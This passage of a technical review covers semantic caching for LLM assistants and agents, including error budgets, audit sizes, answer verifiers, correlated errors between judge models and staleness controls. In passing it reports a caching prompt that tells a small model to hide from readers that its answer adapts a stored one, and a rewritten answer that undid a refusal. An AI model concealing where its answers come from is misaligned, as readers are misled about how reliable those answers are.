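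However, the hit rate was 1.2%, so adding the hits enlarged the cache by only about 1%. That small difference could explain the gap only if it compounded as the stream went on. The order of requests might matter more, for example if the original file spreads out paraphrases of the same question in a way that keeps any single entry from collecting many labels.

Neither study varied the rule for adding entries or the order of requests separately, so their results can't identify the cause. Testing one version of vCache with both rules and both orders would identify it. Until then, an operator who wants to forecast savings would have to replay its own traffic.

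### Spending the budget across a whole stream

vCache applies δ to each request separately. Suppose that one stored answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and another a 1.5% chance. Serving both would give an average error of 0.8%, within a 1% budget, but vCache would serve the second only two times in three. Cui and colleagues designed a cache called Surplus that pools the budget, so that safe answers leave room for slightly riskier ones.

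1. **Sharing labels.** Surplus groups paraphrases into clusters. If a fresh model answer confirms that a stored answer suits a differently worded question, the new question joins the cluster. If the stored answer was wrong, the new question starts a cluster of its own. An entry with few labels can then draw on those of its cluster or, failing that, on a pooled estimate from clusters with similar records.
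2. **Scoring the risk.** From these labels, Surplus estimates the chance that the stored answer is wrong for this request, again pessimistically. It uses the score only to rank requests, so the score can be wrong as a percentage and still be useful.
3. **Sorting into bins.** Each request goes into one of 48 bins, which run from a risk of one in 10,000 up to near certainty.
4. **Opening bins.** Every 100 requests, Surplus estimates how many errors would result from serving the lowest-risk bins and adds a margin for uncertainty. It opens as many bins as fit within three-quarters of δ. At most three bins can open at a time, but any number can close at once.
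5. **Auditing.** A random fifth of the requests in open bins go to the model anyway, which shows whether the stored answer would have been right. Requests in closed bins also go to the model, so those bins keep receiving labels at no extra cost.
6. **Keeping a ledger.** Surplus compares the errors it has probably made so far with the number that the budget allowed up to that point. If it has overspent, it lowers the permitted error rate until the account recovers.

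For example, three-quarters of a 1% budget allows 75 wrong answers in 10,000 requests. Suppose the audits have caught 20 requests whose stored answer was wrong. Audits cover one request in five, so Surplus estimates that four wrong answers reached users for each one caught, or 80 in total. With the settings that Cui and colleagues chose, exceeding the allowance by five cuts the permitted error rate from 0.75% to about 0.42%, which closes the riskiest open bins. Surplus makes a second estimate from the bins' error rates and uses the higher of the two.

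The table gives the results at δ = 1%. The first three streams are shuffled. ClassificationSorted is the topic-ordered stream on which the frozen threshold failed, and Combo mixes several datasets. Errors per hit is the average error rate divided by the hit rate.

| Stream | Requests | vCache: hit rate | Budget used | Errors per hit | Surplus: hit rate | Budget used | Errors per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
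| LmArena | 51,037 | 16.4% | 12% | 0.7% | 25.5% | 52% | 2.0% |
| Classification | 36,000 | 17.4% | 50% | 2.9% | 25.5% | 63% | 2.5% |
| SearchQueries | 120,000 | 3.5% | 41% | 11.8% | 6.9% | 66% | 9.6% |
| ClassificationSorted | 45,000 | 38.9% | 37% | 1.0% | 36.4% | 65% | 1.8% |
| Combo | 27,500 | 7.6% | 41% | 5.4% | 9.5% | 64% | 6.7% |

Surplus stayed within δ in all 15 combinations of stream and budget, and its worst run used 84% of the budget. Every other method in the comparison exceeded δ in at least one combination, though vCache did so in only one. Across the shuffled streams, Surplus served 40% more hits than vCache. When Cui and colleagues removed both the ledger and the labels from misses, Surplus exceeded its budget on the sorted stream by up to 23%. Removing only one of them did not have this effect. They also prove that the audit estimate is right on average whatever the order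 of requests, but they don't prove that Surplus will always stay within δ.

Using more of the budget isn't always an improvement. On LmArena, Surplus served an extra 9.2% of requests from the store compared with vCache, but wrong answers rose by 0.4% of requests, or about one error for every 23 extra hits. The extra hits would save money overall if each one saved two cents and each error cost ten cents, but they would lose about $2.60 apiece if each error led to a $60 refund.

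### What an average leaves out

Suppose a support agent receives 10,000 requests a month, 100 of them about refunds. A 1% error budget allows 100 wrong answers, so the agent could answer every refund request wrongly and still stay within the budget. vCache offers some protection because its limit applies to each request, provided that the logistic curve has the right shape and requests keep coming from the same mix. Surplus gives up that protection by pooling the budget. An operator could set a separate budget for refunds, but the cache would then have to learn from refund requests alone, and 100 a month would supply few labels.

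The budget also counts a misdirected support ticket and a ruinous trade as one error each. Conformal risk control can use losses in dollars instead, as long as there is a maximum loss. The condition becomes

(total loss in the sample + maximum loss) / (n + 1) ≤ permitted average loss

If a request can lose at most $60 and the permitted average loss is two cents per request, the operator needs at least 2,999 labelled requests, even if none of them produces a loss. A single $60 error in the sample doubles that number. It is not obvious how to do the same calculation for a harmful prescription, because the harm has no agreed dollar value or upper limit.

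Operators most worried about rare disasters can give them more weight. *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* (2026) ranks losses by size and takes a weighted average in which larger losses get at least as much weight as smaller ones. If 0.5% of requests each lose $60 and the rest lose nothing, the ordinary average is 30 cents. Putting all the weight on the worst 1% of requests raises the average to $30. A limit on this weighted average is much more sensitive to a few large losses, though someone still has to decide how much weight to give them.

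What counts as an error depends on who or what supplies the label. In live use, the only feedback vCache and Surplus get is whether a stored answer agrees with a fresh one. When Cui and colleagues replaced LmArena's class labels with the judgments of a 27-billion-parameter language model, vCache's hit rate at δ = 1% fell from about 16% to 3.0%, and Surplus's fell from about 25% to 4.8%. Both still stayed within the error budget, but errors were now defined by the model's judgments instead of the class labels.

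Human checks show that the class labels err in both directions. Among search queries with similarities between 0.80 and 0.97, Xin and Abouelseoud's annotator found that 10 of 25 matches labelled wrong were reusable and 3 of 25 labelled right were not. Surplus stayed within its budgets when Cui and colleagues flipped 5% or 10% of its labels at random. Random mistakes are an easier test than systematic ones, such as a judge that regularly misses the difference between pausing and cancelling. The labels also don't show whether an answer has gone out of date since the model wrote it, which needs separate controls.

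### How many answers to audit

An operator can avoid relying on the logistic curve or the benchmark labels by checking a random sample of hits against the truth. The difficulty is the size of the sample. If a share p of hits is wrong, the chance that n independent checks find no error is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, because e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. Solving for p gives the earlier limit of 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It approximates the no-error case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, one of nine families of bounds that Basu compares in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026).

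For the $60 action with a two-cent saving, the limit was 0.033%, or one extra error in 3,000 reuses. To support the claim that a cache is within this limit, the operator needs 9,000 checks if none finds an error, about 14,200 if one does, and about 18,900 if two do. A cache with a true error rate of 0.011%, a third of the limit, would still have only a 37% chance of completing 9,000 checks without an error.

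Surplus audits one in five of the requests it would otherwise serve with a stored answer, so 9,000 audits would require 45,000 such requests. At its SearchQueries hit rate, it would have to receive about 520,000 requests to get that many. Users would receive unchecked stored answers to the 36,000 requests it didn't audit. At an error rate of 0.1%, about 36 of those answers would be wrong, which would cost more than $2,000 if each led to a mistaken $60 refund.

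In a safer trial, the cache looks up a stored answer for each request and records any match, but the model still answers every request. After 9,000 matches, the operator has given up only $180 in savings, or two cents per match. But comparing the stored answers with the model's fresh ones shows only whether they agree, and people may be needed to check whether they are correct. At a dollar per check, checking all 9,000 would cost as much as 450,000 reuses save.

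Basu's method gets tighter bounds from small samples by starting from the error pattern in a related domain. An operator might use evidence from one product line to shorten the trial for another, but the audits would still have to represent the hits that the cache will serve. If most of the 9,000 audits come from a few popular questions, the operator learns little about the rare ones. The audits also lose their value when the operator changes the model, the embeddings or the policy that the answers describe.

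## Checking a stored answer before it is used

Auditing a sample of cache hits shows an operator how often the cache is wrong, but to keep wrong answers from being used, the system has to check each answer first.

A stored answer can fail a check because it doesn't fit the question or because it isn't true. Suppose a customer asks how long a subscription can stay paused, and the store holds "up to three months". That fits the question, but it has been false since the company cut the limit to one month. The store may also hold accurate instructions for cancelling, which don't fit the question. A verifier that reads only the question and the stored answer can catch the cancelling instructions, but it would need the current policy to detect that "up to three months" is out of date.

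### A verifier for doubtful matches

Xin and Abouelseoud tested a verifier that runs before the cache replies. They used two similarity thresholds:

1. If the best match scores 0.97 or more, the cache serves the stored answer without a check.
2. If it scores below 0.97 but above a lower threshold, which they varied from 0.80 to 0.95, the match is in the grey zone. The verifier reads the new question and the stored answer, and the cache serves the answer only if the verifier's score is high enough.
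3. If it scores below the lower threshold, the request goes to the LLM.

The researchers replayed about 210,000 requests, 60,000 from LmArena and 150,000 from SearchQueries, and later added 60,000 questions from Quora. They again used the class labels to judge correctness, so the tests measured whether a stored answer fit the request, not whether it was true.

They first simulated a perfect verifier, which looked up the benchmark's own labels, to find out how much a verifier could help. They then tried a small off-the-shelf model trained to rank web passages by relevance to a search query. Finally, they fine-tuned that model (trained it further) on labelled grey-zone examples from each collection. The table shows the change in hit rate, in percentage points, compared with a single threshold with the same error rate.

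| Collection | Perfect verifier, best setting | Off-the-shelf verifier, range | Fine-tuned verifier, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LmArena | +20.6 | +0.9 to +3.1 | +6.9 |
| SearchQueries | +27.9 | −1.7 to 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Quora | +11.3 | −0.5 to 0.0 | +0.9 |

On SearchQueries, the off-the-shelf verifier did worse than similarity alone. Xin and Abouelseoud found that reuse was correct for 68% of requests in the 5% of the grey zone that the verifier scored highest, compared with 73% in the 5% with the highest similarity. Relevance is a poor guide to whether an answer fits. For example, Quora has questions about both George H.W. Bush and George W. Bush, and a passage about one looks relevant to a question about the other. The verifier's small size was not the problem, since two larger off-the-shelf models ranked the matches about as well.

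Fine-tuning the verifier on the first 70% of the grey-zone examples raised its AUC on the rest in all three collections, from 0.72 to 0.88 for LmArena, from 0.60 to 0.71 for SearchQueries and from 0.63 to 0.74 for Quora. The fine-tuned verifier beat the single threshold at all 18 settings tested. Training took 43 minutes on an ordinary processor for LmArena and under six minutes for SearchQueries. But on SearchQueries, fine-tuning helped only once there were about 1,000 labelled examples, and with 500 or fewer it made the verifier worse.

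They also tested a simpler rule that forbids reuse when the two questions have different main verbs, as in "pause my subscription" and "cancel my subscription". The rule did not improve the verifier's ranking of the remaining matches, because those included harder cases such as "convert audio to video" and "convert video to audio".

### The errors that get through

Matches scoring above 0.97 skip the verifier. On SearchQueries, about 17% of the hits at that threshold were wrong according to the benchmark's labels, or about 2% after correcting for bad labels.

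An error rate of 2% may be acceptable for a search page, but on a $60 refund it means an expected loss of $1.20 to save two cents. The grey-zone rule does no better on LmArena. After a similar correction for bad labels, the caches with verifiers answered about 1.3% of requests wrongly at hit rates of around 90%, or roughly 1.5% of hits. An agent that acts on stored answers therefore needs to check near-identical questions too. Raising the upper threshold to 0.99 sent more of these questions to the off-the-shelf verifier, which rejected many good matches and made the cache worse than a plain threshold on both LmArena and SearchQueries.

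The check took about 33 milliseconds and ran only on requests in the grey zone, so the average delay per request was about 9 milliseconds on LmArena and Quora and 19 on SearchQueries. These delays were measured on a hosted verification service that Xin sells, from one location and without heavy traffic.

### Labels and drift

A company that fine-tunes a verifier on its own traffic has to get labels from audits or customer feedback, and some will be wrong. When Xin and Abouelseoud flipped training labels at random, fine-tuning still helped with about 30% of them wrong, but did harm at 40%. But customers who can't tell that an answer is out of date will all make the same mistake of approving it, and the verifier will learn to approve it too.

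The method also failed on one of two sets of real support traffic. Xin and Abouelseoud used public exchanges on Twitter between customers and two companies, Amazon (2015–2017) and Comcast (2014–2017). They treated two questions as equivalent if the company had sent nearly the same reply to both. Fine-tuning raised the AUC for Amazon from 0.67 to 0.72 but lowered it for Comcast from 0.86 to 0.68. The share of Comcast's grey-zone matches that were reusable rose from 1.0% in the period that supplied the training examples to 5.2% in the later test period. More training data didn't help, and with 2,000 examples the AUC for Comcast was 0.295, much worse than guessing.

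Amazon's verifier was also much less tolerant of bad labels than the benchmarks suggested, since fine-tuning stopped helping once 5–10% of them were wrong.

An operator can watch for this kind of drift by tracking the share of grey-zone matches that turn out to be reusable. Two standard statistical tests detected the change at Comcast and raised no alarm for Amazon. However, one of them needed 664 of the 1,106 later examples to detect the change, and an agent acting without review could make many mistakes before then.

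Even without drift, most of the answers a verifier approves can be wrong if few matches are reusable. Suppose 1% of grey-zone matches are reusable, and a verifier approves 80% of those and only 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 matches, it would approve 80 reusable answers and 495 wrong ones, so 86% of the approved answers would be wrong. The 1% figure depends on how Xin and Abouelseoud grouped the companies' replies and may be too low, but an operator should measure the share of reusable matches before relying on any verifier.

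The choice of verifier also depends on how the operator measures performance. Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* that the usual tests reward a model for ranking good matches above bad ones, even if its scores are unusable at any fixed threshold. A cache has to decide on each request as it arrives, so it needs scores that mean the same thing across requests.

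### Checking fit with explicit rules

PayPal's internal system for answering staff questions about business data uses rules to check whether a stored answer fits a new question. Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources*, report that questions such as "MAU in Q1 2024" and "MAU in Q1 2025" (MAU is the number of monthly active users) often have a similarity above 0.95. The cache therefore uses similarity only to find a candidate. It then checks that the two questions match in metric, region, period, type of analysis and direction, such as growth or decline. It also checks whether an answer about "current" data has expired. If any check fails, the system computes a new answer.

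Rathore and colleagues tried this on 200 questions, most of them written to fool a cache. The cache reused answers for 47 of the 54 true paraphrases and none of the 146 lookalikes. Using similarity alone, it would have reused answers for all 146. The extra checks took about 20 milliseconds. None of the 47 reused answers was wrong, but with so few cases, the true error rate per reused answer could be as high as 6%. The designers also chose the test questions to match the mistakes the rules cover.

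Atalar and colleagues build a similar rule into their cache for conversations. Each entry has a key listing the entities and constraints that the answer depends on, such as the city Paris and the language French. The cache never reuses an answer stored under one key for a question with a different key. Such rules suit an agent because an engineer can read them and add to them after a mistake. They work less well for questions with no fixed vocabulary, where a program may fail to extract the detail that matters.

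*LaCache* (2026) describes a check that needs no list of rules. The model starts writing a fresh answer, and the cache compares the first few words with the opening of the stored one. If they match, the user gets the stored answer; otherwise the model keeps writing. This would probably distinguish answers about pausing a subscription from answers about cancelling one. It could still miss a difference that comes later in the sentence, as when both answers begin "You can pause your subscription for up to".

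### Checking after the reply

Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures*, argue against making users wait for a language model to check doubtful matches. Their system, Krites, checks them in the background after the user has a reply. It uses two stores, one of answers the operator prepared and reviewed in advance and one of answers the model wrote in live use.

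1. A user asks, "What's the word on my dog having honey?" The closest reviewed question is "Can my dog have honey?", but its similarity is below the threshold.
2. The user gets an answer from the live store or from the model, as in an ordinary cache.
3. In the background, an LLM judges whether the reviewed answer would also have been acceptable.
4. If so, Krites copies the reviewed answer into the live store under the new wording, so that the next person who asks in that way receives it.

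Singh and colleagues simulated Krites on LmArena and SearchQueries with a perfect judge, again using the benchmark's labels. The share of requests that received a reviewed answer rose from 8.2% to 19.4% on LmArena and from 2.2% to 8.6% on SearchQueries. The total hit rate stayed the same, so Krites improved the answers but did not reduce model calls. The simulation also sent every request that missed the reviewed store to the judge, however low the similarity, which would be expensive with a real model as the judge.

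In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with human reviewers on 99 of 100 grey-zone pairs, though a sample this size is consistent with disagreement on up to about 5% of pairs. Singh and colleagues also calculate an upper limit on the harm from a bad judge by multiplying the share of judged pairs that it wrongly approves by the share of traffic that the copied answers serve. This limit is too low when few pairs match. If 10 pairs in 100 match and the judge approves all of them plus one that doesn't, it has wrongly approved 1% of the pairs, but 9% of the answers that Krites copies are wrong. The limit would hold if it used the share of approved answers that are wrong, provided people request those answers no more often than the others.

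Checking a stored answer after sending it is acceptable when the answer is only text. The user who triggers the check still gets the unchecked reply, but the operator can send a correction after discovering a mistake. If an agent has already sent a refund to the wrong person or placed a trade, a check that finishes even a second later doesn't recover the money.

An earlier approval does not make a stored answer safe to act on. The judge approved the answer for one wording of a request on a particular day, but the system may return it later for a request that is only similar. When an action is irreversible, the system therefore needs to run the check after it finds the stored answer and before the agent calls the tool.

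The objection about delay is also weaker for actions. A customer waiting for a refund won't notice 33 milliseconds and would probably accept the few seconds a large model might need. The agent can acknowledge the request at once and hold the refund until the check finishes. Fast trading is an exception, because the price may move while the agent waits.

### Rewriting the stored answer

In *TweakLLM* (Cheema, Aamir and colleagues, 2025), a small model rewrites a stored answer to fit the new question when the match has a similarity of at least 0.7. The model receives the new question, the old question and the old answer. Below 0.7, a large model answers from scratch. In the paper's tests, the small model was Llama 3.1 8B and the large one was GPT-4o, which cost about 25 times as much per output token.

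They use two large collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS, to estimate the savings. In WildChat, 40% of queries had a match above 0.8. If the small model handled those, the total cost would fall to about 61% of the original (0.6 + 0.4/25). In LMSYS, 68% had such a match, and the cost would fall to 35%.

The evidence on the quality of rewritten answers is mixed. In a survey of students with 175 usable responses, people were about as satisfied with rewritten answers as with GPT-4o's own. In side-by-side comparisons, they preferred the rewritten answer or called it a draw 274 times and preferred GPT-4o's 213 times. On LMSYS, a panel of three GPT-4o judges rated the fresh answer better in more than half of cases in every similarity band. The share of rewritten answers it rated as equal or better rose from 28% at a similarity of 0.7–0.8 to 48% above 0.9.

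Rewriting can fix a mismatch that would otherwise cause a false hit, such as an answer about why something is good when the user asked why it is bad. It can also introduce errors. For example, a model that adapts cancelling instructions to a question about pausing might change the verb but leave in a sentence about losing access at the end of the month. If the original answer was approved, that approval doesn't cover the rewritten version, which nobody has reviewed. In their prompt, Cheema and colleagues also tell the small model that the stored answer is high quality and that its reply must not reveal that it is adapting one. A factual mistake in the original is therefore likely to survive, and readers have no hint that the answer came from a store.

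Xin and Abouelseoud tested rewriting on answers that their verifier had rejected. A second model call judged 22–61% of the rewritten answers wrong, depending on the collection. The judging was too strict, since it marked down sound answers that differed from a reference in format or rounding. In one serious failure, though, a user had asked for pornographic streaming sites, and the nearest stored answer was about software for downloading videos. The reference answer was a refusal, but the rewritten answer declined and then suggested downloading tools.

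A rewritten answer needs the same checks as a new one before an agent uses it. A small model produced it from text written for someone else, and any assurance that the stored text was correct does not carry over to the rewritten version.

### Looking up the fact

None of the methods so far establishes that an answer is true. For a fact that a company keeps in a database, such as an order's status or a customer's balance, the agent can read the system of record. It then has no reason to keep the stored value, even for comparison. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) describes an experiment in which a program reads the value from the authoritative source and replaces the old value with it, without having a model evaluate it.

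A lookup can still go wrong if the agent writes the wrong query. Rathore and colleagues give the example of the average order value for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, a region that appears as EU, EMEA, MEA or EUROPE depending on the table. A query with the wrong code may run without an error and return a plausible number. Their system retries when a query fails, for example because a column doesn't exist, but a query that runs successfully doesn't trigger a retry. On 100 test questions, an LLM grader gave the system 97.8% for choosing the right tables but only 84.6% for the queries themselves. For a refund, a fixed query that takes only the order number, written and tested by an engineer, is safer than one that a model writes each time.

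Databases can also contain mistakes, as when a courier marks a parcel as delivered before leaving the depot. Many statements in a stored answer, such as an explanation of who qualifies for a refund, don't correspond to any database field.

### Comparing each claim with a document

When a stored answer states a policy or gives an explanation, a verifier can compare it with an authoritative document. The verifier splits the answer into claims, finds the passages relevant to each one, and decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. The system rejects the answer unless the document supports every claim.

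Language models are often tested on deciding whether one text supports another, and they still make many mistakes on difficult cases. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had labelled. The models disagreed with the majority of people on 28–36% of the pairs. The sample was chosen to include many pairs that the human annotators had disagreed on, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so a current model reading a clearly written policy should do better. Still, the result suggests that vague wording in a policy will lead to mistakes whichever model does the checking.

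The search for passages can also fail. Suppose a stored answer says that customers can return items within 30 days for a full refund. The returns page supports this, but a page on clearance sales says that clearance items qualify only for store credit. A search for passages similar to the answer may find only the returns page, and the answer passes. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems in which agents control their own searches, describes this as a general weakness of searching once. The search misses evidence spread across documents that don't resemble one another, and the model can't go back for what is missing. An agent can search again, for instance for exceptions to the policy, but only if it suspects there are some.

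Comparing claims also can't catch omissions. An answer that explains how to pause a subscription, but leaves out that pausing ends a discount, contains no false claim for the verifier to find. A checklist of points the answer must mention would help, but someone has to write it.

### Running a test

Some stored answers are programs, calculations or sequences of steps, which the agent can test by running them. If an answer gives a refund as $40 for two returned items, a program can add up their prices to check the amount. If an answer contains code, the system can run it on sample inputs in an isolated environment. The isolation matters more when the code comes from a stranger.

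A test gives evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgment, but only for the cases it includes. Code that calculates refunds correctly for ten sample orders may fail on an order with a gift voucher. A test copy of the billing system may also have different permissions or data from the real one. A step can run successfully and still be inappropriate. A command that cancels a subscription will pass a test of whether it cancels subscriptions, even if the customer asked to pause the subscription.

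If a model writes both the answer and the test, it may make the same mistake in both. For example, a model that wrongly sets the pause limit at three months will write a test that accepts three months.

### Asking a second model

When there is no database, document or test to consult, an operator can ask a second model whether the answer is correct. This works well only if the two models make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how much the overlap matters. Suppose that two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and that ρ is the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

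p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 5% of false claims, a second accepts 10% and their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both, so the second model catches 90% of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for models' written answers, 2.1% get past both and the second model catches 57% of the first one's mistakes. The share caught is r in the expected-loss rule, so an operator who assumes independent errors will underestimate the losses that remain after the check. Gorbett and colleagues add that the correlation may be higher when one model checks text that another has written.

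Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on five datasets and found that, in some cases, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Each false claim in the tests was paired with a true opposite, so falsehoods were far more common than in a typical store. Using models from different families didn't help much, and each model's accuracy mattered more than its family. When the researchers read the models' judgments from their internal states, the correlation between models was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the researchers read the same states in another way.

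Other studies also find that models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies, so the problem may persist as models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that general language models, including each vendor's more capable versions, share errors even with a different kind of automated judge.

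Adding more models brings little extra protection. Kohli calculates the number of independent votes in a panel of k models as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, which is far too low for a unanimous vote to authorise a $60 refund.

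Agreement between models is better evidence of a correct answer on some subjects than on others. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models gave a unanimous wrong answer to none of 530 maths problems, but to 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions. Four of those six were genuine errors, each caused by a convention or assumption that all the models shared. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a smaller test, all four models failed on 6 of 46 questions from the same science benchmark, although faulty answer keys may explain some of these. Many customer support questions are more like the science questions than the maths problems, because the answer depends on a company's own rules, which may differ from common practice.

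Gorbett and colleagues describe an easy way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answer. The operator asks two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "the pause limit is more than one month" and "the pause limit is one month or less". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if both models do this, they share an error. The check misses models that are consistently wrong, and training a model to avoid contradictions makes such errors harder to see.

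A second model is likely to help more if it has information the first one lacked. Two models that learned an outdated three-month limit from old web pages may both approve a stored answer that repeats it, while a single model that reads today's policy page can reject it.

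## Keeping stored answers current and with the right users

An agent that checks the current policy page before every reuse won't repeat an outdated policy, but it has to do a lookup and a comparison each time. Operators therefore also try to remove stored answers when they become wrong. They have to limit each answer to the users, organisations, places and policy versions for which it holds as well.

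Outdated material has already contributed to a failure at Amazon. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company's retail site had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, one of which locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. Amazon said publicly that in one recent incident, which it didn't identify, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company denied that AI was the cause and blamed its own systems for letting a user error spread so widely. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times had reported that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before a meeting about them. By Amazon's account, a person read the advice before acting on it and didn't realise it was out of date.

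### Expiry times and change notices

The simplest control is a fixed expiry time, often called a time to live (TTL). Hariharan suggests keeping a shopping assistant's product searches for 2 hours, because stock changes hourly, and its general buying advice for 12 hours. An example in Microsoft's manual keeps answers for 60 seconds. A fixed expiry is easy to set up because the cache needs no connection to the source, but without that connection the cache can't respond when the source changes. If the subscription company cuts its pause limit at noon, an answer stored at 11:55 with a 24-hour expiry stays wrong for almost a day.

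The operator can instead remove an answer when the record behind it changes. To allow this, the cache must record which answers depend on which records. The engineering blog tianpan.co recommends storing each answer with the versions of the documents it came from, the permissions of the user who received it, and the versions of the model and prompt. When someone edits the pause policy, the cache can delete every answer that relied on the old text. Without those details, the operator must either wait for the answers to expire or empty the whole cache.

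Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), part of a standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data, combines expiry times with change notices. A server attaches an expiry time to each document or list of tools it sends. If the server later sends a notice that something has changed, the stored copy becomes stale at once, even if it has not expired. McCaffrey (2026) explains in the design proposal, *TTL for List Results*, that notices alone were not enough. They usually need a connection that stays open, which is hard for many programs to maintain, and simple servers had to support them even if their lists never changed. The expiry time also limits the damage if a notice never arrives.

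Under the standard, the expiry period starts when a program receives the result. If a shared gateway holds a result for almost five minutes and passes it on with the original five-minute expiry, the agent may use it almost ten minutes after the server produced it. The standard also lets a program use an expired result when it can't reach the server. That is reasonable for displaying a help page, but an agent about to change an account without review should wait or hand over to a person.

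A store sometimes rejects a correction as a duplicate of the fact it corrects. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that several agents can share. When two conflicting facts both entered the store, MemClaw marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases, within about six seconds. But a duplicate filter runs first, and it rejected 206 of 400 entries. Many of these were exact copies produced by the test. Others were probably corrections, since a correction can have nearly the same wording as the old fact, as with "the limit is three months" and "the limit is one month."

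### Checking the source version at each reuse

The system can also compare versions when it retrieves an answer. Shah tested the four checks described earlier on documents in which he had changed the numbers, making answers based on the old text wrong. With similarity alone, 35% of requests in one collection and 51.5% in another received a wrong stored answer. The checks reduced those shares to 0% and 1.5%, mainly by blocking nearly all reuse. One of 200 requests in the first collection and four of 200 in the second got a stored answer, and three of those four answers were wrong.

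Almost all the protection came from the check that looks for the answer's words in freshly retrieved text. Removing the version check barely changed the error rate. An operator would still be unwise to drop the version check, because Shah's word check ignores anything shorter than three characters. If a return window shrank from 30 days to 14, the word check would not detect the change, but the version check would, because the version number changes whenever the page does.

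The version check also reacted to differences in how the model had worded its answer, even when the documents were the same. As a result, the hit rate for exactly repeated questions fell from 41% to 4% in the first collection. The check should compare only the versions of the sources.

### Estimating the risk that an answer is stale

Nobody sends change notices for most of the open web. A program can ask a web server whether a page has changed, but this rarely helps. In *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) tried it with 53 pages whose servers appeared to support such requests. Only 11.3% replied that the page was unchanged, and most of the rest sent the whole page again, though some of those pages may have changed. The request also saved little time, taking 565 milliseconds on average, compared with a median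 of 915 milliseconds for fetching a page from scratch.

Mansoor and colleagues therefore built FreshCache, which estimates the risk from the age of the stored material and the type of question. They collected web pages for 8,072 questions and fetched them again after 1, 12 and 24 hours and after seven days. From the changes they saw, they fitted a half-life for each class of question, which is the time after which a page has an even chance of having changed. If h is the half-life and t is the age of the stored copy, the chance that a page has changed is

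P(page) = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

FreshCache stores final answers, the lists of links that searches return, and the content of pages. For each kind of material, a multiplier m adjusts the risk:

P(stale) = 1 − (1 − P(page))^m = 1 − 2^(−m × t/h)

The multiplier is 1.5 for answers, 1.2 for lists of links and 1 for page content. The permitted risks are 10%, 20% and 35%. Page content has the loosest budget because the model will combine it with other pages in a new answer. Setting P(stale) equal to the budget ε gives the greatest age at which FreshCache may reuse something:

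t = (h / m) × log₂(1 / (1 − ε))

For a class with a 15-hour half-life, h / m is 10 hours for answers. With a 10% budget, the logarithm is 0.152, so an answer may be reused for 1.52 hours. A 16-day half-life gives a limit of about 1.6 days. The table shows the limits for every class.

| Class | Typical content | Half-life | Answer | List of links | Page content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeless | History, definitions | 22 days | 2.2 days | 5.9 days | 13.7 days |
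| Slow | Company and policy facts | 16 days | 1.6 days | 4.3 days | 9.9 days |
| Medium | Financial and other news | 15 hours | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 9.3 hours |
| Fast | Live scores, prices | 3 hours | 18 minutes | 48 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| Real-time | Traffic, weather | 30 seconds | Never | Never | Never |

The 30-second half-life is an assumption, because many of the fastest-changing pages blocked the program that collected the data. The 22-day half-life for "timeless" questions looks short because it measures changes to pages. A page about a medieval battle may get a new layout while the date it gives for the battle stays the same.

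When an answer is too old, FreshCache looks for a usable list of links. This saves a search, but the system still has to write a new answer from the pages. Mansoor and colleagues also trained a small neural network to estimate the risk from 25 features, such as the type of answer and how often a website changes. They compared both versions with other caches on 31,201 questions, including paraphrases, using material stored 24 hours earlier. They counted a reuse as stale if any page behind it had changed.

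| Cache | Searches avoided | Stale reuses |
|---|---|---|
| GPTCache-style cache, fixed expiry for each class | 72% | 14.9% |
| vCache, 10% error budget | 47% | 7.2% |
| SCALM, which favours popular entries | 96% | 5.2% |
| FreshCache's three stores with fixed expiry | 99% | 23.1% |
| FreshCache, formula | 98% | 3.3% |
| FreshCache, neural network | 97% | 0.1% |

Many of the page changes were harmless. A small language model judged that 34.3% of 396 detected changes would make the stored answer wrong. The share was 4.5% for timeless questions and 67% for real-time ones. In a separate test on 250 questions, only 17.2% of detected changes led to a wrong answer. The stale rates in the table therefore overstate how many stored answers had become wrong.

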